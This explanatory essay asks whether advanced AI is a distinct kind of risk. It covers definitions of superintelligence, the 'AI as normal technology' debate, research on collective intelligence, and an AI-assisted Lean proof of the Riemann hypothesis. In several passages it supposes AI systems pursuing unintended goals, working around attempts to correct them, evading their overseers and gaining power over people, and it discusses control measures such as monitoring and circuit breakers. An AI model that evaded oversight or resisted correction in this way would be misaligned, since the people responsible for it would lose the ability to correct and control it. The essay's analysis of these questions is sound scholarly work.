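# Is AI a distinct kind of risk because it could exceed humanity's collective intelligence and understanding?

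## What is the claim that AI is a distinct kind of risk?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, from reading X-rays to proving theorems. Like cars, plastics and nuclear power, AI brings harms that governments try to limit. Many researchers think advanced AI also carries a danger that those technologies did not. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2020) wrote that AI raises the same questions as every major technology, along with a more fundamental fear that it may end the era of human control on Earth.

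The reasoning behind that fear has five steps:

1. AI could come to exceed what humanity can do collectively.
2. People may not understand such systems, or the results that the systems produce.
3. Such systems could gain power over people.
4. Nobody can fully know their capabilities in advance.
5. So the usual ways of managing technological risk fail.

Advocates often combine several of these claims. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records one such argument from four speakers. They argue that a superintelligent machine need not resemble a human mind, so people would fail to recognise or predict what it does, which would let it dominate or harm them. This argument goes from a gap in understanding to a loss of power in two steps, and each step needs its own defence.

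### Training, agents and superintelligence

In ordinary software a programmer writes the rules. A tax program works because somebody typed in the rates and thresholds, and anyone who reads the code can find them there. Most current AI comes about differently. Developers set up a neural network, a very long series of simple arithmetic operations whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random. A training program feeds in an example, such as the opening words of a sentence, compares the network's output with the right answer (here, the word that actually came next) and computes a single number, the loss L, that measures the error. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight w would reduce that error, and the program moves the weight a little way in that direction:

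w(new) = w(old) − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. After an enormous number of repetitions the network predicts text well. Further training then favours the answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

The network learns to translate French from examples rather than from rules someone wrote, which is why one method can serve so many tasks. Learning from examples also makes the network hard to understand. The developers choose the data and the training procedure, and they can print out every weight, but as Müller notes, they still cannot tell which regularities in the data the network relies on.

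An AI agent pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line, whereas a trained model that answers a question and stops is not yet an agent. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) attribute the difference to the agent's ability to choose an intermediate action, carry it out, examine the result and continue without a person's approval at each stage. They treat this autonomy as a fact about engineering and deployment that assumes nothing about consciousness. They also distinguish the freedom operators grant a system from how reliably the system uses it, since a system with broad permissions may do badly on long tasks while a far more capable one works under close supervision.

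The term "superintelligence" is prominent in the debate largely because of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His short piece *Superintelligence* (2009) defines it as a general intelligence far better than the best human minds at every important kind of thinking. His 2014 book of the same name, quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), defines it more loosely as an intellect far above the human level "in virtually all domains of interest". The book leaves open how such a machine would work and whether it would have experiences.

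Human-level AI would be much less capable than superintelligence. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks. They use "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for one that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of experts at virtually everything people do. AlphaGo is not an ASI because it is superhuman only at the board game Go. Physics and the theory of computation would limit even an ASI. Bostrom expected AI to take less time to get from human level to superintelligence than to reach human level, because a machine that could improve its own design might speed up its own improvement.

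The first premise has its full strength only if AI surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. A machine could outthink every individual scientist, and so satisfy Bostrom's 2009 definition, but still fall short of what all scientists achieve together. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) notes that expectations range from AI that surpasses the brightest human minds to AI that surpasses humanity's combined intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that humans are a poor standard of generality, because they are good only at the tasks that matter for their existence and overlook the rest. If so, "beyond human" has to mean better at some stated list of tasks.

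*Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that President Trump urged the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 to call frontier AI "super intelligence". This political use of the word renames existing products and is unrelated to any of these thresholds.

The argument for a distinct risk does not depend on when superintelligence arrives. None of the five steps above contains a timetable, so someone who expects superintelligence in eighty years can accept them all. Views on timing vary. In 2009 Bostrom wrote that human-level machines did not seem imminent, but by October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was telling an audience of economists and bankers to expect rapid change. Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 477* that AI has begun to operate at the frontier of human science and that the world is in "the early stages of the singularity",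 the point at which AI progress feeds on itself. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes a "superintelligence perspective" that AI will automate AI research within a few years, soon afterwards surpass the most capable people at virtually every cognitive task, and then transform the world very quickly. Williams observes that each of these claims combines a view about the direction of change with a view about its speed.

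### How the premises bear on the conclusion

In ordinary risk management, engineers list what can go wrong, estimate how likely and how severe each failure is, test the product, add safeguards, release it, and correct it after accidents. Poor understanding and unknown capabilities undermine the early steps, because a team cannot test for an ability it has not thought of. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) describes this as a problem of "unknown unknowns", which it attributes to the opacity of current systems. Superior ability and power undermine the last step, because correcting a product after an accident requires that people can still recall it or switch it off.

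Either premise can therefore be false while the other is true. A weak system that nobody understands may be hard to test, but it doesn't threaten anyone's control. A very capable system that people understood thoroughly might be manageable. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine" whose adherents expect superintelligence soon and expect its operators to keep control of it, so that the first state or company to build it could overwhelm every rival. That would be a grave danger, but humans would still hold the power. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" also expect superintelligence soon, but they deny that anyone is on course to keep control of it.

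Sienicki and Sienicki doubt that a system's risk depends so heavily on its ability. A system may excel at mathematics and have little influence outside the setting in which people use it, while a more limited system can outpace its overseers if enough institutions connect it to important decisions. They point out that aircraft crash and industrial plants malfunction too, so failures alone do not make AI exceptional. If anything sets AI apart, in their account, it is that AI systems could combine work across many domains with rapid communication, the use of external tools, long sequences of actions and deployment in very many places at once. Essential institutions that share one model could all fail together. They add that none of this establishes an existential outcome, though it gives a reason to look for one. Their argument makes the case for distinctness depend on deployment as much as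 on intelligence.

### Three tests of a difference in kind

Suppose a dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any year, and a failure would kill 1,000 people. The expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the harm, is 0.1 deaths a year. If a larger dam has the same chance of failure but would kill 10,000 people, the expected loss is one death a year. The risk is ten times as great, but the water would still cause damage by running downhill, hydrologists could still map the flood zone, and stronger spillways and evacuation plans would still help.

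Suppose a new pathogen appears, and the best guess again puts the expected loss at one death a year. The pathogen copies itself from person to person, so the final toll is hard to predict from the quantity first released. The guess has no record of earlier outbreaks to support it, and mutation may soon make it out of date. To contain the pathogen, health authorities need isolation, contact tracing and perhaps a vaccine instead of spillways.

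The larger dam and the pathogen have the same expected loss, but they differ in three other ways, which can be used as tests for AI. The first test is whether AI could cause disaster in a way that earlier technologies could not. The second is whether the standard methods of listing hazards, estimating odds, testing and correcting no longer give reliable protection. The third is whether the risk needs a different response, rather than more of the usual precautions.

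The tests do not measure severity. A new cold virus is different in kind from a dam but may kill nobody. The results also depend on what is being compared. To an epidemiologist, a new pathogen is one more member of a well-known family. The claim about AI compares it with earlier technologies in general, and it could be true relative to dams and cars but false relative to something more exotic.

Not every danger from AI is a distinct kind of risk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates the risks of accident and misuse from the risk that AI systems adopt goals against human interests. A terrorist who uses a chatbot to design a toxin is a familiar threat with a better tool. But a system that pursued a goal its makers never intended, and worked around their attempts to correct it, would pose a kind of risk that dams and cars do not.

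It is less clear whether standard risk methods work for superintelligent AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) fits such an AI into an ordinary risk diagram, with the AI as the hazard and an arrow from it to the harmful event. But it also finds that discussions of sudden loss of control focus on preventing such a system from existing or aligning it with human preferences, and produce few concrete scenarios or risk models, so engineers have little detail to put in the diagram and act on.

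### AI as normal technology

The most developed opposing thesis is in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published in April 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The title is meant as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. The essay argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. It also argues that people can and should keep control of AI, and that doing so requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough.

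Narayanan and Kapoor begin their case with how inventions come into use. Researchers invent a method, firms build products from it, and people and organisations slowly rearrange their work around the products. Benefits and harms arise mainly in use, and each stage can move only so fast. Electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole factories around the production line. Where errors could do serious harm, safety slows adoption further. The health-software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics to treat the sepsis, which gave the answer away during testing. Narayanan and Kapoor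 expect such difficulties to keep adoption slow wherever the stakes are high.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but deny that this must give AI systems dangerous power. They see many workable forms of control between approving every action by hand and trusting a model's training, including audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system past a set threshold, and the security principle of least privilege, which gives a program access only to what its task requires. They find "superintelligence" incoherent as usually conceived, because they think AI should be compared with people who themselves use AI. They regard accidents and arms races as old problems with known remedies. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts disastrously against its developer's or user's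 intent, "speculative", meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero.

The legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens divide the governance of new technologies into risk analysis and precaution, which come before any harm, and liability and resilience, which deal with harm once it arises. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with them that the first two suit AI badly, because its risks are so hard to determine before deployment. They add that nobody has a precise model, or a useful class of similar past events, from which to calculate the odds of an AI catastrophe. This comes close to conceding the premise about unknown capabilities. But they rely on resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and limit the damage, while someone who expects AI to gain power over people will doubt that recovery would be possible.

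The right policy response depends on which of these views is correct. Nonproliferation means keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or a ban on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Such limits look necessary if superintelligence can escape control, but if AI is normal technology, they concentrate power and leave many applications exposed to a flaw in one model. Open models help defenders if AI is normal technology, but could make an uncontrollable system harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that compromise on these measures is unlikely to work, though both camps can support transparency, early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers.

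### What "normal" does not mean

The word "normal" has misled many readers, and the two writers returned to it that September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They do not mean that AI is minor or harmless. They put it on the scale of the industrial revolution, and they expect inequality, mass surveillance and concentrated power to be serious dangers. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that AI is nothing like a hammer or a toothbrush. The two writers leave military AI out of their analysis.

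"Normal" also does not mean predictable. The guide cites the spread of AI companions and cases of "AI psychosis", in which flattering chatbots harm their users. Both surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many had forecast had not happened by the time the guide appeared. Finally, the thesis does not predict that capabilities will stall. It holds that AI's effects will be gradual even if capabilities advance rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. Evidence against it would have to come from what AI does once people deploy it.

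In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that their framework would hold even if AI could improve itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the system. But they conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement were achieved. By July 2026, Narayanan had made this condition part of the thesis, saying the framework was correct and useful "unless and until" such a discontinuity arrived. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

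The fullest rebuttal is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. It rejects claims including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that control without alignment is enough, and that policymakers may give "speculative" risks a low priority. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) attributes the wider dispute more to different beliefs about history and technological change than to technical facts. Both sides interpret the same adoption figures as support for their view, which is consistent with that explanation.

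*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on an online forum, makes a criticism that does not depend on any forecast. It objects that Narayanan and Kapoor infer that AI is continuous with past technologies from the claim that its impact will be gradual, which does not establish continuity. The objection is fair, since a pathogen that spreads slowly is still a pathogen. But slow adoption would give regulators the time they need to investigate, legislate and correct mistakes. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about speed, ordinary institutions might cope with AI even if it involves a new cause of harm.

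## What would it mean for AI to exceed humanity's collective intelligence?

The claim that AI could exceed what humanity can do collectively needs a standard of comparison. There are at least four to choose from:

1. The best individual: the AI does a task better than any one person working alone.
2. The best team: it does better than the best small group, such as a handful of mathematicians working on one proof.
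3. The best institution: it does better than the best organisation, such as a drug company with its staff, laboratories, records and procedures.
4. Civilisation with all its tools: it does better than everything humanity can bring to bear, including markets, universities, computers and the knowledge of earlier generations.

Bostrom's 2009 definition of superintelligence requires a system to surpass individual humans, and Google DeepMind's requires it to surpass something closer to an institution. Neither requires it to surpass human civilisation as a whole.

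A threshold means little without a task, a time limit and a budget. An AI might beat ten engineers over a weekend but lose to them over a year, because a year gives them time to build a prototype and learn from it. The thresholds also don't always get harder in the order listed, since a large organization such as a ministry doesn't write better poems than a single poet.

The relevant threshold also depends on the danger. If the fear is that nobody on Earth could correct an AI system, the system should be compared with civilisation as a whole. But usually one team in one company monitors a system day to day, and the system might evade that team's oversight long before it could outdo everybody else.

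### Why human achievement is mostly collective

No person alive could rebuild the modern world alone in a lifetime. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, argue that inventions come from societies much as thoughts come from networks of neurons, and that no single genius is necessary. At least 22 people had made incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Swan, one or the other of whom is usually taught as the inventor. Darwin and Wallace arrived separately at natural selection after reading the same essays by Malthus and travelling among islands. Luck also matters, as when a chocolate bar melted in Percy Spencer's pocket while he was working near a radar set, which led to the microwave oven. Muthukrishna and Henrich admit that these are selected cases, and that nobody has measured how much each route to invention contributes across a fair sample.

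A model that Henrich published in 2004 explains why the size of a population matters. Suppose every learner in a generation tries to copy the most skilled person alive. Copying usually goes wrong, so on average the learners end up a distance α below that person. Their results also scatter, by an amount that depends on a number β, and a lucky or inventive few do better than the person they copied. The more learners there are, the further the best of them is likely to stand above the average. With the skewed bell curve that Henrich used, called a Gumbel distribution, the best of N learners stands β ln N above the average, where ln is the natural logarithm. From one generation to the next, the best skill therefore changes by

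change = β ln N − α

Skill rises only if ln N, where N is the number of learners, is greater than α/β. If α is five times β for a craft, a population needs about 150 learners to keep skill from declining. For a harder craft, with α seven times β, it needs about 1,100. A band of fifty would gradually lose both crafts, even though nobody in it had become less clever.

In the formula, contact between people raises N, while writing, teaching and printing lower α. Tolerance for unusual behaviour raises β, which produces more failures along with the occasional improvement.

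Evidence from several settings fits the model. Oceanic islands with larger populations and more contact with their neighbours had more tools and more complex ones. A city with twice the population of another tends to produce more than twice as many patents. These are correlations, and inventive people may move to cities. Laboratory experiments give better evidence of cause, though only for small tasks. In one, Muthukrishna and his colleagues started with a generation of experts and then varied how many people each learner could copy. Skill fell faster and settled at a lower level when learners had fewer people to copy.

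Larger groups also have more trouble coordinating, and growth helps only if people can still combine what they know. Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues (2022), in *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, model people who each have a learning capacity b and face M fields of knowledge. Someone who studies one field reaches skill b but has little in common with other specialists, while someone who studies every field can talk to everyone but reaches only b/M in each. A small town therefore has a general physician, while New York can support a doctor who treats one part of the kidney, if other doctors cover the rest of the body.

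### Measuring the intelligence of a group

Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) asked whether the same holds for groups. They tested 699 people in groups of two to five. In the first of two studies, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, judging moral questions and negotiating over limited resources. Each group then played checkers against a computer.

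Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. Woolley and colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying quantities behind many scores. They found one factor, which they called c, that accounted for 43% of the variation between groups, against 18% for the next. A group's c predicted its result at checkers with a correlation of 0.52, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The average intelligence of its members had a correlation of only 0.18 with that result, which could be chance in so small a sample. The second study, of 152 groups, gave similar results, with the first factor accounting for 44% of the variation.

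Across the two studies, c was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (a correlation of 0.26). It was lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking. Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because women did better on the emotion-reading test.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the result. In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) pooled data from 857 groups and found that c correlated at just 0.26 with performance on separate tasks. About 80% of the studies were too small to detect such effects reliably. Woolley and her collaborators had reproduced the factor in every attempt, but no independent attempt had fully succeeded. The original team later combined 22 of its own studies, covering 1,356 groups, and again found a factor, which explained 44% of the variation. But Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) point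 out in *High-performing teams* that this analysis left out studies that used other tests. In their own experiment with 85 students, two factors fitted the data better than one.

Researchers also dispute what c measures. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found that members' average IQ explained about 80% of the differences between groups. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which the single factor appeared only for tasks with one correct answer.

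The dispute matters for AI because it is about whether able members are enough to make an able group. If Bates and Gupta are right, a team of very capable AI agents should usually perform very well, whereas Woolley and colleagues' view implies that it could still do badly because its members interact badly. Neither result is much evidence about institutions or civilisation, since groups of five people working for an afternoon have no archives or apprentices and hardly any division of labour.

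### Speed, quality and numbers

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind does, only much faster. A quality superintelligence thinks better than a human, not just faster, much as a human thinks better than a chimpanzee. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many general domains, according to the definition that the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* takes from the book.

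Speed is the easiest of these to picture. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that an artificial neuron could run a million times faster than a biological one. If thought sped up by the same factor, a year of thinking would take about 32 seconds. But that figure is for individual neurons, and a machine may need far more operations than a brain to reach the same conclusion. Bostrom expected better architectures and learning methods to matter more than speed, though he thought they were harder to predict.

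The collective form depends on copying. Training a human physicist takes more than twenty years, and each new physicist has to start from childhood, whereas a copied AI starts with everything its predecessor had learned. A thousand copies that each worked at ten times human speed would supply 10,000 years of labour in one year, as much as a large institution. In Henrich's formula, exact copying reduces α to zero, so even a small population never loses a skill.

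Shared memory would help further. If all the copies can read and write to one store, thousands of them can learn about a fault within a minute of one agent discovering it. But developers retrain the largest language models only at long intervals, because training is so expensive, and until then the copies can only exchange notes, without acquiring new skills in their weights. Ten thousand agents would also write more notes than any one of them could usefully read, so they would need summaries, specialists and managers, as human organisations do.

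It is an open question whether such a population could build up knowledge over generations, as human societies have. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) attributes human cumulative culture to competition, population pressure and social relationships, which keep creating new problems for people to solve. It suggests that something similar may have begun on the internet, where people and AI systems now produce text that later systems can learn from. This is a conjecture about a mechanism, and it leaves open how far the process could go.

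### Why copies do not simply add up

Exact copying also removes the scatter. If nothing makes the copies differ, β is zero too, so β ln N is zero for any N. A million identical copies would keep all their knowledge but discover no more than one copy would.

A vote shows the same effect. Suppose three judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right, which has a probability of 0.6³ = 0.216, or if exactly two are, which has a probability of 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. Together that makes about 65%. For 101 judges, the majority is right whenever at least 51 of them are:

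P = Σ (from k = 51 to 101) C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101−k) ≈ 0.98

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right. The majority is thus highly accurate even though each judge is mediocre. But if all 101 judges make identical errors, they give the same answer to each question, so their majority is right 60% of the time, the same as one judge alone.

Real groups fall somewhere between. If the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, the share of correct votes varies as much as it would with

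n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For 101 judges and a correlation of only 0.1, that comes to about nine. Adding more judges never takes it past ten. Numbers can even do harm: if each independent judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

More copies can help with some tasks even when a majority vote would not. If an answer is easy to check, only one copy has to find it. Suppose a single attempt at a proof has a 3% chance of success and a computer can verify any proof it receives. The chance that at least one of 101 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.97¹⁰¹, or about 95%. Identical copies can also divide a job with separate parts, such as searching 101 archives.

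Developers can make copies differ by adding randomness to their answers, giving them different instructions or combining different models. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues suggest building societies of models that hold different perspectives and debate one another in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). They also note that large models are least accurate where their training data were sparse. Models trained on much the same text probably share many of these weaknesses, so a debate among them may not expose their shared errors. The number of copies is therefore weak evidence of which threshold a system has passed.

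### Corporations and markets as existing superintelligence

E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. In a November 2025 talk, reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he counted corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples because each can do things that individuals cannot. He pointed to Kaizen, a Japanese system of factory improvement in which managers gave workers carefully chosen information about the wider production process. The workers used it to improve their own steps without having to understand everything that goes into a car.

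Farrell and colleagues apply a similar idea to AI. A market price condenses what millions of people know about costs and wants into one number, which buyers can act on without knowing the rest. In their view, a large language model similarly condenses a vast body of text into a form that people can question and rearrange. They therefore class such models with print, markets and bureaucracies, and think it is a mistake to treat them as developing minds. They accept that an artificial system could in principle explore the world, revise its beliefs and set new goals as humans do. Their description is a better fit for a model that answers questions than for an agent.

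Two of these authors, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, went further in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology*. They doubt that current models or their near successors will make the trade-offs of government more reliably than people do collectively. For example, in the 1930s the US Work Projects Administration had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. No calculation can determine how much of one aim is worth how much of the other, so better calculation wouldn't settle the choice. This limits what "better than an institution" can mean for political choices, but not for questions with a right answer, such as whether a molecule binds to a protein.

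The usual reply to the institutions objection is that institutions are made up of people, run at human speed, and cannot exceed their members' insight on every problem.

The fact that institutions consist of people matters most for controlling them. A corporation needs employees to carry out its decisions, and employees can refuse, resign or go to the police. A collective of AI agents would lack this check, though it often fails in human institutions too. Farrell and Shalizi recount that in Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

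Legislatures and courts work at human speed, but institutions that rely on fast automated systems, such as financial markets, can already act faster than their staff can respond. Automated high-frequency trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers for trading, because people could not have intervened quickly enough.

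A group can know things that no single member knows, so the point about insight is wrong if it denies this. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, which introduces a collection of research on animals, humans and machines, highlights this kind of knowledge. A narrower version of the point still holds, because some problems cannot be divided. An aircraft company can divide a design into thousands of problems, each small enough for one engineer. But if ten thousand club chess players pool their suggestions, somebody still has to recognise the winning move when it comes up. Each piece of reasoning in a human institution has to fit inside a human mind or a tool that people have built, while an AI collective might reason in larger pieces.

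Weyl is therefore right that surpassing every individual is nothing new, and anyone who fears AI for that reason alone should also fear large companies. But his examples, corporations and democracies, are part of civilisation, so they are not precedents for surpassing it. He also argued that engineers make digital systems dangerous when they separate them from people, because the systems then lack the feedback that keeps a collective stable. A self-sufficient collective of AI agents would be an extreme case of that separation.

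### The moving baseline

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who use AI, rather than with people alone. They argue that tools and knowledge determine what people can do far more than biology does. People today differ little in body or brain from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate, so by their ancestors' standard they are already superintelligent. In their view, AI is one more tool, and each advance in it raises the abilities of the people who use it.

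It would be hard for an AI system to outperform a person who uses it. The person can always do exactly what the system recommends, so the two together never have to do worse than the system alone. This is true almost by definition, and it leaves open how much the person contributes.

Suppose an AI system diagnoses 90 patients in 100 correctly. A doctor who corrects four of its ten errors, and leaves its correct answers alone, raises the total to 94. Now suppose the doctor cannot tell which answers are wrong, overrules ten of them at random, and diagnoses 80% of those patients correctly. On average, the total falls to 81 + 8 = 89, one fewer than the system gets right alone. The person's contribution depends on recognising the system's mistakes, which may require some understanding of how it reaches its answers.

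Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that in chess, a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. They expect few real-world tasks to be like that, because most don't depend on rapid calculation. When a job does need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Chance makes every election partly unpredictable, and they think good human forecasters are already close to the limit of what can be predicted.

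Scott Alexander, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, objected that there is no reason to expect evolution on the savanna to have brought human forecasting to its best possible level. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that their claim was never about unaided brains. Better polling and training improve forecasts, and research done with AI can too, but Narayanan and Kapoor think trained teams with fairly simple tools can get nearly all the accuracy the data allow. Contests between AI systems and human teams can test this claim.

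The moving baseline, which compares AI with people using AI, is a good guide as long as AI complements human work, so that people can tell good output from bad and have time to act on the difference. Better AI then also helps them check AI, and a comparison with unaided people would exaggerate the danger. The baseline is a poor guide once the person adds nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that someone who must approve every decision tends to start approving them without scrutiny. If a company's manager signs whatever its AI system proposes, the company still counts as people using AI, but its decisions involve no more human judgement than if the system ran alone.

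The comparison also assumes that the AI serves the person's interests. If the worry is about a system that works against its users, its abilities cannot count as theirs. The fair baseline is then people together with the other AI systems they have good reason to trust, and it rises with the capability of those systems.

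## Where has AI already outdone organised human effort, and did people understand the result?

Mathematics offers the clearest cases, because an open problem is one that the whole profession has failed to solve. Specialists may work on a famous conjecture for generations, and each can build on everything the others have published. An AI system that settles one has outdone the best individual and the best team, at least on that task. Mathematics also separates verification from understanding, which usually go together. Verifying a result establishes that it is correct, while understanding it means being able to explain why it holds, well enough to predict new cases.

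### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, is about how the prime numbers are distributed. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and near x roughly one number in ln x is prime. Adding up 1/ln x for every whole number from 2 to a million predicts about 78,627 primes, which is 129 more than the true count of 78,498. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives the simplest version of the hypothesis, which is that the error for the numbers from 1 to n never exceeds √n, up to logarithmic factors. For a million, √n is 1,000. If the hypothesis is true, the primes stray from the prediction no more than they would if a biased coin had decided whether each number was prime.

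Riemann's own version is about the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, extended to complex numbers. He conjectured that every zero of this function, apart from a well-understood set, has a real part of exactly 1/2. On a graph, these zeros would all lie on one vertical line, and any zero to the right of it would make the prime count less regular. Aaronson notes that AI had proved by October 2026 that none of these zeros lies more than 3/8 from the line. That limits the error to about n^(7/8), or 100 trillion when n is 10^16. The full hypothesis would limit it to about 100 million.

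On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. It also covered the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Alpöge published no paper with the full argument. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

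The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki mapped the code in an online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). According to the atlas, the argument has one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that follow from it:

1. A certain sum over the primes measures how far they run ahead of expectation. The hard estimate shows that this sum stays below a ceiling only slightly higher than √x throughout some very long stretches of numbers, each running from Y to Y^(3/2), with Y as large as one likes.
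2. A zero to the right of the line would push the sum through the ceiling somewhere in such a stretch. So there are no zeros to the right.
3. The zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line. A zero to the left would need a partner to the right, so there are none to the left either.

All the difficulty is in the estimate. Its proof uses chains of about √x "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. When x is a million, a chain has about a thousand lifts. Number theorists could therefore see quite soon how the conclusion follows from the estimate, but not why the estimate is true.

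Alpöge chose the problem and steered the search towards a setting in which he hoped two simpler ideas would combine. Claude then did much of the technical work. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He released the proof before he had mastered all the mathematics in it, and said so. This complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's idea that AI should be compared with people who use AI. A person using AI did prove the theorem, but he could not have vouched for every part of the argument himself and relied on Lean to do so.

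### How a proof checker works

A proof in Lean is a sequence of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The idea is easiest to see in a very small proof. Write S(n) for the next number after n, so that 1 is S(0), 2 is S(1), 3 is S(2) and 4 is S(3). Addition has two rules:

- Rule A: a + 0 = a
- Rule B: a + S(b) = S(a + b)

The proof that 2 + 2 = 4 then goes as follows:

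- 2 + 2 = 2 + S(1), by the definition of 2
- = S(2 + 1), by rule B
- = S(2 + S(0)), by the definition of 1
- = S(S(2 + 0)), by rule B
- = S(S(2)), by rule A
- = S(3) = 4, by the definitions of 3 and 4

A computer can check each line by comparing the symbols with the rule, without understanding what a number is. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this comparison, using more general rules.

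This is why a checker can give certainty without insight. A step's validity depends only on the rule and the lines it cites, so a proof with a million valid steps is as sound as one with six, whether the steps came from a professor, a language model or a random search. Insight depends on the proof as a whole. A reader needs to know which ideas the argument relies on, why they fit together, and which of the 17 million lines are routine, and the kernel computes none of this.

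The checker can still mislead people if they give it the wrong statement to check. Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published four questions to ask of any AI-written Lean proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, answered them within a day of the release. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly Mathlib's statement, so nobody had redefined a term to make the theorem trivial. Several checkers written in different programming languages also accepted the proof.

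Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independently written kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas on which the theorems rest and found no errors.

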